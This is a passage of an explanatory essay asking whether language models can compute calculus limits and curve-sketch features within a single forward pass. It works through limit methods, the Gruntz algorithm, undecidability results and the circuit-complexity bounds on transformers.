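# Can a language model solve limits and curve-sketching problems without visible computation, and what would that show about its internal computation?

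## What it means to solve a problem without visible computation

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Suppose a student asks one what value (1 − cos 2x)/x² approaches as x approaches 0. The fraction has no value at x = 0, because top and bottom are both zero. The model replies "2" and writes nothing else. The reply is correct (at x = 0.1 the fraction is already about 1.993). Someone working on paper would first notice that 1 − cos 2x behaves like 2x² when x is small, and would then divide by x². Here 2x² is the leading term, the part of an expression that dominates near the limit point.

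We cannot tell from the single character "2" whether the model ever represented 2x² internally. It may have memorized the answer from an identical exercise in training, applied a crude rule that happened to work, or formed the leading term internally and used it. Limits and curve sketching (working out the rough shape of a graph from its formula) suit this question because we can name their intermediate results in advance. No published study appears to have tested either without written steps, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as arithmetic, integration and competition mathematics, and it carries over only in part.

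### From the question to the first token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The software first splits the text into tokens (words, fragments of words, digits, symbols) and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer applies attention, which lets each position in the text take in information from earlier positions, and then transforms the list at each position separately. The list at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. In the limit above, attention might carry to the position of the question's last symbol the information that the function is a cosine, that x is multiplied by 2, and that the denominator is a square.

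After its last layer, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, as Raschka explains in *next token prediction*. The software picks a token with a high score, prints it, appends it to the input, and runs the network again. Each run, from the input to the prediction of the next token, is called a forward pass.

This loop matters because the number of layers limits the serial depth of a pass, which is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that information travels at most L steps through L layers, because a hidden state draws only on the layer below. A longer question adds positions that are processed in parallel, but it doesn't add depth. Depth grows only when the model writes a token and the token comes back as input, so a model that writes T tokens gets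 T passes in sequence. Even the easy limit, solved as it would be on paper, has a serial depth of two, because the division has to wait for the leading term.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, ryan_greenblatt equates answering immediately with answering in one forward pass, which is strictly true only for the first token of the answer. If the student changes the 2 in the problem to a 3, the limit becomes 9/2, which a model may write as three tokens. By the time it writes the final 2, the 9 is already part of its input. This helps the model little here, because it has to get the numerator right first.

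The other complication is that looped transformers send their hidden states through the same layers several times before producing a token. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examines one of these models.

Huginn, a looped model, has eight distinct layers, but with 16 rounds of looping a hidden state goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layer steps. A looped model can therefore do much more serial computation before an immediate answer than its number of distinct layers suggests. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* attributes a similar design, "recurrent depth", to OpenAI's GPT-6.

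### Short replies that are not silent

Around 2022, language models did poorly on simple word problems when they had to answer immediately. Researchers then put worked examples in the prompt, which led the model to write out its own intermediate steps. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The reasoning text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. Many models now write one by default, and much of it is hidden from the user.

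Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how this looks from outside. Newer Claude models return an empty reasoning field unless the developer asks for more, and a developer who does ask gets a summary, which a different model writes. One sample response in the documentation consists of an empty field followed by "The answer is 12,231." OpenAI's service works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which the customer pays for and cannot read; in a sample usage record they make up 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens. Visibility is a product decision. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models expose the raw chain of thought and its hosted models do not, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* makes clear. For the network it makes no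 difference whether anyone reads the text, because each token returns as input and buys another pass either way. (Hidden reasoning of this kind is text, and has nothing to do with hidden states, which are numbers inside a pass.)

An application can also hide tool calls. The model writes a request, for example to a computer algebra system, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model continues its reply. Anthropic counts this whole loop as one turn. If the application displays only the last line, the reader can't tell whether the algebra system or the network evaluated the limit.

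A short reply may also contain working. "Since 1 − cos 2x ≈ 2x², the limit is 2" looks like a bare answer, but the model writes the leading term before it writes the 2. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) calls this reuse of a written intermediate result the "scratchpad effect". It can still happen with the reasoning feature switched off, when, according to Anthropic, intermediate work gets "compressed into the response itself or skipped".

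A silent answer is stricter than all of these because it begins with the first token the model produces, with no reasoning text, hidden reasoning tokens or tool calls before it. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, the experimenters elicited such answers by instructing Huginn to return only the final answer and giving it four examples with bare answers. Huginn got 19% of questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" right. That is a poor score for arithmetic on three one-digit numbers, but it is little evidence about stronger models and no direct evidence about calculus.

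Two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, cannot be tested in the ordinary way because users cannot turn off their reasoning. Users can turn it off in Claude Haiku 5.5 except at the highest effort settings, and some OpenAI models have an effort setting of "none". Even with reasoning off, an experimenter has to check that the model wrote no intermediate steps.

### A limit is one number, a sketch is a list

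The limit above has a one-token answer, so it is easy to test silently. A curve sketch is harder to test fairly. For example, a text description of the graph of y = x²/(x − 1) would give a vertical asymptote (a line the curve approaches without end) at x = 1, a slanted asymptote along y = x + 1, a local maximum at (0, 0) and a local minimum at (2, 4).

A model could begin that list with its first token and still do little of the work internally. Once it has written that the local minimum is at x = 2, it needs only a substitution to find the height, 2²/(2 − 1) = 4. The earlier items serve as intermediate results for the later ones, much as a chain of thought would. A correct full sketch is therefore weak evidence about what the network can do in one pass, even when no reasoning text precedes it.

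It is fairer to ask only for a result that comes late in the usual method, such as the height of the local minimum. By that method, the model has to find the derivative, solve for the two turning points, decide which is the minimum and substitute, all before it writes its first token. Wrong answers are informative too. A reply of 2 gives the minimum's location instead of its height, and a reply of 0 gives the height of the local maximum. A reply of 0 could also come from taking the lower of the two heights, since this curve's local minimum is higher than its local maximum. A single reply of 4, the correct answer, could be a lucky guess at a small whole number, so a serious test needs many curves.

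### Recall, shortcuts and intermediate results

Recall means producing an answer stored from training on the same or a nearly identical problem. A model that relies on recall should be more accurate on more familiar problems. It should do well on (1 − cos x)/x², a common textbook example whose limit at 0 is 1/2, and make mistakes when the coefficient is changed to 7, perhaps by answering 1/2 again.

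Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared models' predictions with the frequencies of the tokens that followed the same context in the training data. The two agreed almost perfectly for a significant fraction of inputs, and agreement generally rose with model size and training compute, but a long tail of inputs diverged. The agreement is consistent with both recall and calculation. If textbooks nearly always print the right value after a given limit, a model that calculates the value will match the frequencies as well as one that looks it up. The tail doesn't demonstrate calculation either, since Izzo considers several other sources for it, including sampling noise in the frequencies.

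A shortcut is a rule that maps surface features of a problem to an answer and fails on identifiable cases. A very crude one, copying the number in front of x, gives the right answer to the opening example. The limit of (1 − cos ax)/x² as x approaches 0 is a²/2, which equals a when a is 2. A model using this shortcut would wrongly answer 3 when a is 3, where the limit is 9/2, and 4 when a is 4, where the limit is 8. Unlike a model that relies on recall, it would make the same kind of error on familiar and unfamiliar problems.

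The more problems a shortcut works on, the harder it is to distinguish from knowledge. The rule "square the coefficient and halve it" gives the correct limit of (1 − cos kx)/x² as x → 0 for every k, and someone might reasonably call it knowledge. But it fails on (cos x − cos 3x)/x², where applying it to the 3 gives 9/2 and the limit is 4.

In intermediate-result computation, the network internally forms a quantity the solution needs and uses it to produce the answer. If a model forms the leading term 2x² from 1 − cos 2x, it should be able to use that term with other denominators. Over 5x² the limit is 2/5, over x it is 0, and over x³ no finite limit exists. The hidden states should also contain some trace of the leading term, and altering that trace should change the answer to match. Researchers can test these predictions about the hidden states with probes and activation patching.

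The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes two models trained to multiply. One had standard training and scored below 1%. The other learned from examples with written steps that the trainers gradually removed, and it reached 100%. The researchers could decode running sums from the hidden states of the second model but not the first. A model may therefore be able to use intermediate results without writing them down, at least after training designed to make it do so. The result does not show that a general-purpose model does the same with cosines, and decoding a quantity is weaker evidence than showing that the answer depends on it.

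More than one of the three explanations can apply to a single answer. A model might recall that (1 − cos u)/u² tends to 1/2 and then calculate the factor of 4 that comes from u = 2x. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models mix mechanisms more generally, and argues against reducing what they do to one type, such as retrieving memorised fragments. So the three explanations apply to individual steps at least as much as to whole problems.

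### Why "it only predicts the next token" does not settle the matter

Predicting the next token is roughly all a language model does, but it can do this by recall, by a shortcut or by calculation. The frequent argument that a model cannot be calculating because it only predicts the next token therefore fails. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* stresses that the phrase covers two processes: training, in which the model learns to predict each token of existing text from the true tokens before it, and generation, in which it continues from its own output. Neither process specifies how the network gets from the input to the prediction. In an example from *next token prediction is a misleading term*, a good prediction after "Nine plus nine makes" is "eighteen", and a model can reach it by knowing the arithmetic or by having memorised the sentence.

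Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the point with an analogy to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though people don't think about reproduction while adding numbers. The essay's better evidence is a finding by Anthropic researchers about how Claude predicts line breaks in a page of text. Claude represents the relevant quantities along spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating those curves. This is literally next-token prediction, but it is much more like measurement than like looking up which token tends to follow which, although the finding concerns line breaks rather than limits. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) also rejects the description of these systems as "just" next-token predictors, partly because users get jokes and advice from them, but what users get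 from a model has little bearing on how it arrives at a limit.

Training on next-token prediction need not discourage a model from computing a leading term early, even though that term does not help predict the very next symbol of the question. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) explains why. Later positions draw on earlier hidden states, so during training, later tokens can influence what the model represents at an earlier position. The position just after "cos 2x" could therefore come to hold an intermediate result that is useful only when the answer is due. The paper does not test this on calculus.

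The training task is still relevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that next-word prediction affects model behavior in specific ways, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a minimal planning task that two different architectures failed to learn under standard training. The objective affects which methods a model is likely to learn, but knowing the objective is not enough to identify the method that produced a particular "2". The model's own account is not much help either. Astral Codex Ten remarks that nobody could have discovered the spirals by asking Claude in a chat window.

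## What limits and curve sketches require a solver to compute

The limit of f(x) as x approaches a is the number L that f(x) comes close to when x is close to a. More precisely, for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of L whenever x is within δ of a but not equal to it. The limit does not depend on the value of f at a, which need not exist. People rarely compute limits from this definition. They use standard limits and a few theorems, as *On Computing Limits in a Symbolic Manipulation System* (Gruntz, 1996) explains before giving a procedure that a computer can follow.

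### Four methods for limits

The simplest way to find a limit is substitution. For example, (x² + 1)/(x + 3) is continuous at x = 1, so its limit there is its value, 2/4. A solver may also replace each part of an expression by its own limit, as long as the result is defined. When the result is undefined, it is usually an indeterminate form such as 0/0, ∞/∞, ∞ − ∞, 0·∞ or 1^∞. The form alone doesn't determine the limit. As x approaches 0, the fractions x²/x, 5x/x and x/x³ all have the form 0/0, but they tend to 0, 5 and infinity respectively.

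The limit of a ratio of polynomials as x goes to infinity depends only on their degrees and leading coefficients. For example, (3x² + 5x)/(7x² − 1) tends to 3/7, because the squared terms outgrow the others. If the denominator has the higher degree, the limit is 0, and if the numerator does, the ratio grows without bound. Strzeboński (2021), in *Computing Limits of Quotients of Multivariate Real Analytic Functions*, calls limits of one-variable rational functions easy, and the difficulty begins only with several variables or with functions that are not ratios of polynomials.

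L'Hôpital's rule replaces a ratio f/g with the ratio of the derivatives, f′/g′. It applies when f and g both tend to 0 or both tend to infinity, g′ has no zeros near the point, and f′/g′ has a limit. People forget the last two conditions. As x goes to infinity, x/(x + sin x) tends to 1, but the ratio of derivatives is 1/(1 + cos x), which has no limit, so the rule does not apply. Gruntz shows how the rule can give a wrong answer when g′ has zeros. He divides x + sin x cos x by e^(sin x)(x + sin x cos x). The ratio is e^(−sin x), which keeps oscillating between 1/e and e. Differentiating top and bottom and cancelling a common factor of cos x gives a ratio that tends to 0. The rule does not apply here because g′ is zero wherever cos x is zero, but cancelling the factor hides those zeros.

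The fourth method writes each function as a power series and keeps the leading term. Near u = 0 the two series that matter here are e^u = 1 + u + u²/2 + u³/6 + … and cos u = 1 − u²/2 + u⁴/24 − …

A solver might also evaluate the function very near the limit point and read off the answer. This usually works on homework, but it is not a proof. One of Gruntz's examples is 1/x raised to the power ln ln ln ln(1/x) − 1, with x approaching 0 from the right. Its limit is infinity, but its value is about 0.0002 at x = 0.01 and less than 10^(−7,000) at x = 10^(−100,000). It exceeds 1 only once x is below about 10^(−1,656,520).

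### One limit, several routes

To find the limit of (e^(2x) − 1 − 2x)/(1 − cos 3x) as x approaches 0, a solver can first substitute x = 0, which gives 0/0. Differentiating the top and bottom gives (2e^(2x) − 2)/(3 sin 3x), which is also 0/0 at x = 0. Differentiating again gives 4e^(2x)/(9 cos 3x), whose value at x = 0 is the limit, 4/9.

By series, e^(2x) is 1 + 2x + 2x² + …, so subtracting 1 and 2x leaves 2x² as the leading term on top. On the bottom, 1 − cos 3x starts with (3x)²/2, or 9x²/2. The x² cancels and 2 divided by 9/2 is 4/9. (At x = 0.01 the original fraction is about 0.447, so the answer is at least plausible.)

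The same reasoning works for coefficients other than 2 and 3. For any a and any non-zero b, e^(ax) − 1 − ax has the leading term a²x²/2 and 1 − cos bx has the leading term b²x²/2, so their ratio tends to a²/b² as x → 0. A solver who knows this can find any limit of this form by squaring two numbers and dividing.

How many steps does the problem take, then? It depends on the route, and on what the solver already has in store.

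| Route | Steps that wait for one another | Numbers formed on the way |
|---|---|---|
| L'Hôpital's rule, testing for 0/0 each time | substitute, differentiate, substitute, differentiate, substitute, divide | 4 and 9 |
| Series | expand, cancel, divide | 2 and 9/2 |
| Leading terms known by heart | fill in the coefficients, divide | 2 and 9/2 |
| The formula a²/b² | square, divide | 4 and 9 |

A solver who already knows that L'Hôpital's rule must be applied twice can skip the first two substitutions and use four steps instead of six. The steps also vary in size. "Differentiate" includes applying the chain rule to each function, while "divide" is one operation on two small numbers. The counts are therefore useful for comparing routes but not very useful as absolute measures of difficulty.

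An experimenter can use the right-hand column to decide what to look for inside a model. A network that formed leading terms would compute 2 and 9/2 as intermediate values. Finding 4 and 9 instead would be equally consistent with two rounds of L'Hôpital's rule and with a stored formula.

The formula also fails under small changes to the problem that the series can handle. If the 2x in the numerator becomes x, then e^(2x) − 1 − x has the leading term x, and the fraction grows without bound near 0. If a further 2x² is subtracted from the original numerator, the leading term becomes 4x³/3, and the limit is 0. Problem sets that defeat shortcuts use changes like these, and a solver who handles both correctly must have checked which terms cancel.

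L'Hôpital's rule takes more rounds as more terms cancel, and in some families of limits the number of rounds is unbounded. Showing that xⁿ/e^x tends to 0 at infinity takes n rounds, each lowering the power by one. Gruntz found that two commercial programs of the 1990s, Reduce 3.6 and Mathematica 2.2, returned 0 for x³/e^x but returned x⁴/e^x unevaluated, because both stopped after three applications of the rule. Langmead, who later wrote a package for Reduce based on Gruntz's thesis, illustrates the same cap with x⁷/e^x. A solver who knows that exponentials outgrow powers answers all of these in one step.

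### A curve sketch worked in full

The function f(x) = (x² − 3)/(x − 2) has most of the features that a sketching exercise asks for.

The curve crosses the vertical axis at f(0) = (−3)/(−2) = 3/2. It crosses the horizontal axis where the numerator is zero, at x = ±√3, or about ±1.73. The denominator is zero at x = 2, where the numerator is 1, so the line x = 2 is a vertical asymptote. As x approaches 2, f falls without bound from the left and rises without bound from the right. Long division of x² − 3 by x − 2 gives x + 2 with remainder 1, so far from the origin the curve approaches the slanted line y = x + 2.

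Finding the turning points requires the derivative, which the quotient rule gives as (2x(x − 2) − (x² − 3))/(x − 2)². The numerator simplifies to x² − 4x + 3, or (x − 1)(x − 3), so the derivative is zero at x = 1 and x = 3. It is positive to the left of 1, negative between 1 and 3 (except at 2, where it is undefined), and positive to the right of 3. So f has a local maximum at x = 1 and a local minimum at x = 3, and substituting these values gives f(1) = 2 and f(3) = 6. The second derivative is 2/(x − 2)³, which is negative to the left of 2 and positive to the right, so the left-hand branch is concave down and the right-hand branch is concave up. There is no inflection point because the concavity changes only at x = 2, where f is undefined.

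Some items in a curve sketch can be computed straight from the formula, namely both kinds of intercept, both asymptotes and the derivative, while others depend on earlier results. Finding the zeros of the derivative requires computing the derivative first. Each turning point's height, and its classification as a maximum or a minimum, then require the corresponding zero. Concavity requires the second derivative but not the turning points. The longest chain of steps ends with the height of the local minimum, as it did for x²/(x − 1).

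Rewriting the function first makes the chain shorter. The long division that produced the slanted asymptote also gives f(x) = x + 2 + 1/(x − 2). In this form the derivative is 1 − 1/(x − 2)², which is zero when (x − 2)² = 1, so at x = 1 and x = 3. The solver doesn't have to multiply out any products or factor a quadratic.

A solver can even find the turning points without the derivative. Substituting u = x − 2 turns f into 4 + u + 1/u. For positive u, u + 1/u is at least 2, with equality at u = 1, so the local minimum has height 4 + 2 = 6. For negative u, the same argument with the signs reversed gives a local maximum of height 4 − 2 = 2. In general, (x² − k)/(x − p) has turning points at heights 2p − 2√(p² − k) and 2p + 2√(p² − k) whenever p² is greater than k. For x²/(x − 1), where p = 1 and k = 0, the heights are 0 and 4.

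This weakens the case for using the height of the minimum as a test of silent work. The textbook method reaches the height late, but a solver who knows the formula can compute it from p and k in a few arithmetic operations. A model that silently gave the correct height for many curves would have calculated something, but not necessarily a derivative. The quantity √(p² − k) is safer to look for than the derivative because both methods use it. In the textbook method, it gives the turning points, which lie at p ± √(p² − k).

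### A general procedure for limits

Textbooks leave the solver to choose which method to use for a limit. Early limit programs made that choice with rules of thumb, and failed when those rules did. Gruntz's algorithm replaces the rules with a single procedure for all exp-log functions, which are functions built from constants and x using arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. Maxima, an open-source algebra system, includes an implementation named after Gruntz.

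The algorithm first turns every limit into one where x goes to infinity, then ranks the parts of the expression by how fast they vary. *The Gruntz Algorithm*, from the documentation of Diofant, another algebra library, defines f as dominating g if ln|f|/ln|g| tends to plus or minus infinity. So e^x dominates every power of x, and e^(x²) dominates e^x. But x and x⁵ belong to the same class, as do e^x and e^(−x), because the ratio of their logarithms is constant in each case.

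Four steps follow.

1. Find the most rapidly varying subexpressions, meaning those that no other part of the expression dominates.
2. Choose a quantity ω from their class that tends to 0, and rewrite all of them in terms of ω.
3. Expand the whole expression as a series in ω, treating everything slower as a constant, and take the leading term, c·ω^r.
4. If r is positive, the limit is 0. If r is negative, the limit is infinite, with the sign of c. If r is 0, the limit is the limit of c, and unless c is a constant the algorithm starts again on c.

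One of Gruntz's examples, the limit of (e^(1/x − e^(−x)) − e^(1/x))/e^(−x) as x goes to infinity, shows the recursion. The fastest part is e^(−x), which the algorithm replaces with ω. The fraction becomes (e^(1/x − ω) − e^(1/x))/ω, and its series in ω begins with −e^(1/x), followed by terms that contain ω. The leading power of ω is 0, so the algorithm starts again on −e^(1/x). Here the fastest part is x. With ω = 1/x, the series is −1 − ω − …, and the limit is −1.

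A solver that starts with the fastest part avoids what Gruntz calls the cancellation problem. If it instead began from the inside and expanded each exponential in powers of 1/x, the expansions of the two exponentials in the numerator would agree in every term, because the exponentials differ only by e^(−x), which is smaller than every power of 1/x. The solver would subtract equal terms forever without finding that the difference isn't zero.

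Step 2 can be difficult when several expressions belong to the fastest class. For example, to rewrite e^(2x + 1/x) in terms of e^x, the algorithm has to factor it as e^(1/x) times the square of e^x. According to a comment in an old source file of SymPy, a widely used Python library, this rewriting is the most complex part of the code, and most failures of the algorithm come from it or from the series expansion.

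Gruntz proves that the recursion always ends, given a reliable way to recognise zero. Each round removes the fastest class, and the number of rounds is at most the number of distinct exponentials and logarithms, plus one for x. In his longest worked example, ln ln(x·e^(x·e^x) + 1) − exp(exp(ln ln x + 1/x)), the bound is nine and the main calculation takes three rounds. Ranking two parts by speed is itself a limit problem, so the solver must also compute further limits.

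Cosine is not an exp-log function, but Gruntz extends the method to larger classes. On the 4/9 limit, the method reduces to the leading-term method. Substituting x = 1/t, with t going to infinity, leaves only one growth rate to consider, that of t. Setting ω = 1/t then gives 2ω² over 9ω²/2. Most textbook limits also need only one round and no recursion.

### Recognising zero

These computations require the solver to recognize when a coefficient is zero. This is easy for e^(2x) − 1 − 2x, where the constant terms cancel, the 2x terms cancel, and 2x² is left as the leading term. A solver who misjudges one of these coefficients gets the wrong leading term, and everything computed from it is wrong as well.

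It can be hard to tell that an expression equals zero. Gruntz tried six algebra systems on the limit of ω/(√(1 + ω)·sin²x + √(1 − ω)·cos²x − 1) as ω goes to 0. At ω = 0 the denominator is sin²x + cos²x − 1, which is always zero, and the correct limit is 2/(1 − 2cos²x). Five of the six systems returned 0 because they did not recognise the identity and treated the denominator as a non-zero constant. These were mid-1990s systems, but the mistake is a general one. *Asymptotic Solutions of Polynomial Equations with Exp-Log Coefficients* (2019) gives the exp-log example exp(ln((x − c)²)/2) − x + c. The first term equals |x − c|, so the expression is zero for every x greater than c and positive for every x less than c.

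In 1968, Daniel Richardson proved that no program can always find such zeros for one class of expressions. The class contains everything that can be built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2 and the variable x by addition, multiplication and composition with the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. Weisstein's *Richardson's Theorem* states that it is undecidable whether an expression in this class is zero for every x.

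Computing limits can require deciding whether E is zero, because as ε goes to 0, ε/(E + ε) tends to 1 if E is zero and to 0 if it isn't. No program can decide this for every such E, so no program can compute every such limit.

This is because sin πx is zero exactly when x is a whole number, so a formula with sines can encode whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide that for all equations. The survey *Undecidable problems* (2012) gives such a construction in several variables, then converts it to one variable by substituting expressions such as x sin x and x sin x³ for the variables.

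*The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions* (Laczkovich, 2002) proves that two questions are undecidable: whether a function has a positive value, and whether it has a root. This holds even for functions built by addition and multiplication from only whole numbers, x, and sines of the form sin xⁿ and sin(x·sin xⁿ), without π or absolute values. Allowing the absolute value turns the question about positive values into a question about zero, because f has no positive value exactly when f + |f| is zero everywhere. Many curve sketches start by finding out whether the function has a root, so no general procedure for sketching can cover all functions of this kind.

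Richardson's theorem does not make any particular limit impossible to compute. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) defines a family of yes-or-no problems as undecidable if no algorithm ends with the correct answer for every problem in it. A single question is never undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. The theorem also applies equally to programs that write out their working and programs that don't, so it has no bearing on the difference between a silent answer and a written one.

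The problem is easier for exp-log functions, which contain no sines. Gruntz explains that deciding whether such a function is zero comes down to deciding whether certain constants are zero. Computing enough digits will eventually show that a nonzero constant isn't zero, but no number of zeros after the decimal point proves that a constant is zero. Richardson later devised a procedure that settles both cases, provided that Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is an unproved statement in number theory about which algebraic relations can hold between numbers and their exponentials. *Nonnegativity Problems for Matrix Semigroups* (2023) still gives the result with this condition attached. *What is a closed-form number?* treats the problem as more or less solved in practice. However, *Calcium* (2020), which describes software for exact arithmetic, reports that apparently nobody has implemented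 Richardson's procedure in full, and that numbers such as exp(−e^(−e^N)) are so close to 1 that distinguishing them from 1 takes enormous precision.

None of this is a problem for a student doing a calculus exercise, where the hidden zeros are differences like 2x − 2x or follow from a familiar identity. The student still has to find them before naming a leading term, which adds a step that is easy to overlook when counting.

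### What can run in parallel

In the 4/9 limit, the expansions of the numerator and denominator don't depend on each other, so a solver can compute both at once, but it needs both before it can divide.

The two rounds of L'Hôpital's rule find the second derivative by differentiating the first, but a series expansion gives the same limit from coefficients that can be computed independently. For example, the coefficient of x² in e^(2x) is 2²/2, which can be found without the coefficient of x. A solver with enough room can compute the first several coefficients in parallel, getting 0, 0, 2 for the numerator and 0, 0, 9/2 for the denominator, then pick the first non-zero entry in each list and divide. This takes three dependent steps whether two terms cancel or five, as long as the lists are long enough. It also takes extra computation, most of which the solver discards. That seems like a good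 tradeoff for a network that handles many quantities at once but has a fixed number of layers, although how many layers each step would use is a separate question.

Gruntz's recursion is harder to do in parallel. Each later round works on the leading coefficient from the round before, which the solver doesn't know until that round's expansion is done. An expression with three nested growth rates therefore takes three rounds by this method, however much the solver can do at once within each round. Some families of expressions may allow a shorter method, as the sketch did.

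For the sketch, a solver can start on the intercepts, both asymptotes and the derivative at the same time. Once it has the derivative, it can find the zeros, x = 1 and x = 3. It can then compute the heights, f(1) = 2 and f(3) = 6, while it classifies the two points, because the heights don't depend on which point is the minimum. It must finish the classification only before choosing between 2 and 6 as the minimum value.

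## How much computation fits before the first answer token

A standard transformer runs every question through the same number of layers before the first token of its answer, however hard the question is. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* repeats an estimate that one GPT-3 forward pass contains about 400 sequential operations, or roughly four per layer. The slowest route to the limit of (e^(2x) − 1 − 2x)/(1 − cos 3x), which applies L'Hôpital's rule twice and tests for 0/0 each time, takes six dependent steps. That would leave more than 60 operations for each step.

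Not all of the model's layers are available for the calculus. The early layers have to identify the tokens as a fraction with an exponential in the numerator, and the late layers have to turn the result into a token. A standard network also can't run the same layer twice in one forward pass. If layer 30 holds the rule for differentiating an exponential, the second round of L'Hôpital's rule needs another copy in a later layer, and training may not have put one there.

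The same network can do many computations in parallel. In a question of 25 tokens, attention can compare 300 pairs of positions per layer, matching each position with all earlier ones, and large models run many such sets of comparisons at once. In the limit above, the last position of the numerator could hold the leading coefficient 2 while the last position of the denominator holds 9/2. A later layer could copy both values to one position, and the layers after it could divide them.

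Writing a token lets the model continue a computation beyond the depth of a single pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* explains that in an ordinary transformer, the result of an upper layer can reach the lower layers at later positions only through a visible token. If the model writes "2x²", the next pass starts with the leading term as input and has all 96 layers left for the division. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, but a leading term is short enough to fit in a few tokens.

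### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists model a machine that is wide but not deep as a circuit, which is a network of simple gates that combine bits. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the number of gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if the number of 1s is at least, or at most, some fixed value, and 0 otherwise. For example, a gate with the condition "at most three" outputs 0 on the input 110011, because the input contains four 1s. The class TC0 consists of the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

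In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. They assumed that the number of layers is fixed and that every number inside the network has at most a constant times log n bits of precision, where n is the number of input tokens. They also assumed that the part of each layer that transforms a single position runs in very little memory.

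The precision assumption explains most of the result. A hidden state made of a fixed number of such short numbers has about c·log n bits in total, for some constant c, so it can take only about n^c different values. A circuit of polynomial size can simply store a layer's output for every one of them. Attention adds up short numbers from n positions, and threshold gates can do this in constant depth because they count. A fixed number of layers then amounts to a fixed number of these shallow circuits, one on top of another. (The full theorem also shows that a simple program can generate the circuit for every input length, so nobody can hide the answers to an undecidable problem in the wiring.)

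Other assumptions give very different results. If each attention step can use only the highest-scoring position, a transformer can't even decide whether most of its input bits are 1. With unlimited precision and arbitrarily powerful components, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Merrill and Sabharwal consider their setting more realistic than either, since real models use 16 or 32 bits per number and GPT-3 takes up to 2,048 tokens.

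The theorem covers a model that makes one prediction from a given input. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that it no longer applies once the model conditions on its own earlier output. It therefore applies to the first token of a silent answer, but not to an answer the model reaches by writing out its working.

### Which parts of calculus are shallow

Multiplication of whole numbers is in TC0 because a circuit can form all the partial products of long multiplication at once and then add them in constant depth. Division took longer to settle. *Division is in uniform TC0* (2001) gave the proof, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) cites it.

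Polynomials work the same way, because each coefficient of a product is a sum of products. One example is the limit of (e^x cos x − 1 − x)/x³ as x approaches 0. The x³ coefficient of e^x cos x is the sum of the products of terms from the two series whose powers add up to three. The nonzero products contribute 1/6 and −1/2, which sum to −1/3. The x² coefficient cancels to 0, so the limit is −1/3. None of the products depends on another, so a circuit can compute them all at once and then add them. Expanding a series to a fixed order is shallow in this sense, and so is finding the first nonzero coefficient.

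Evaluating a function near the limit point also requires little depth. John Reif and Stephen Tate proved in 1992 that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms and square roots to many digits. The square-root formula for the height of a sketch's local minimum therefore requires little depth as well. A network could in principle find the limit of (1 − cos 2x)/x² by forming the leading term or by substituting x = 0.001 and rounding, and complexity theory gives no reason to expect one method over the other.

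It is less clear whether reducing a fraction to lowest terms fits before the first answer token. The limit of (1 − cos 6x)/(1 − cos 4x) at 0 is 36/16, or 9/4, and the first token of the usual answer is "9", so the model has to cancel the common factor of 4 before it writes anything. For large numbers this means finding a greatest common divisor, and no known method does this in constant depth, or even in a depth that grows slowly with the number of digits, but a network can store the answers for numbers as small as 36 and 16.

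Theorists expect deeply nested expressions to be a real barrier. The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. It includes all of TC0, and most theorists believe it is larger, though no one has proved this. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that evaluating a Boolean formula (a nested expression built from true, false, "and", "or" and "not") is complete for NC1, so every problem in NC1 can be translated into it by very simple steps. If constant-depth threshold circuits could evaluate all such formulas, TC0 and NC1 would be the same.

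Guhao Feng and colleagues applied this to nested arithmetic with remainders, such as (5 × (6 + 4)) − 3 modulo 7, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). If TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any fixed number of layers there is a length at which no transformer of limited precision and reasonable width evaluates every formula correctly in one pass. A transformer that writes intermediate steps needs only five layers and hidden states of a fixed size, however long the formula is. It rewrites the expression repeatedly, carrying out one more operation each time.

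The same barrier applies to limits, because any Boolean formula can be rewritten as a limit. If true is 1 and false is 0, then "a and b" is the product ab, "not a" is 1 − a, and "or" can be built from these two. Replacing every true input with (sin x)/x, which tends to 1 as x approaches 0, and every false input with x gives an expression that tends to 1 if the formula is true and to 0 if it is false. For example, "not (true and not true)" becomes 1 − (sin x/x)(1 − sin x/x), whose limit is 1. A transformer that could find all such limits in one pass, at any length, could evaluate all Boolean formulas.

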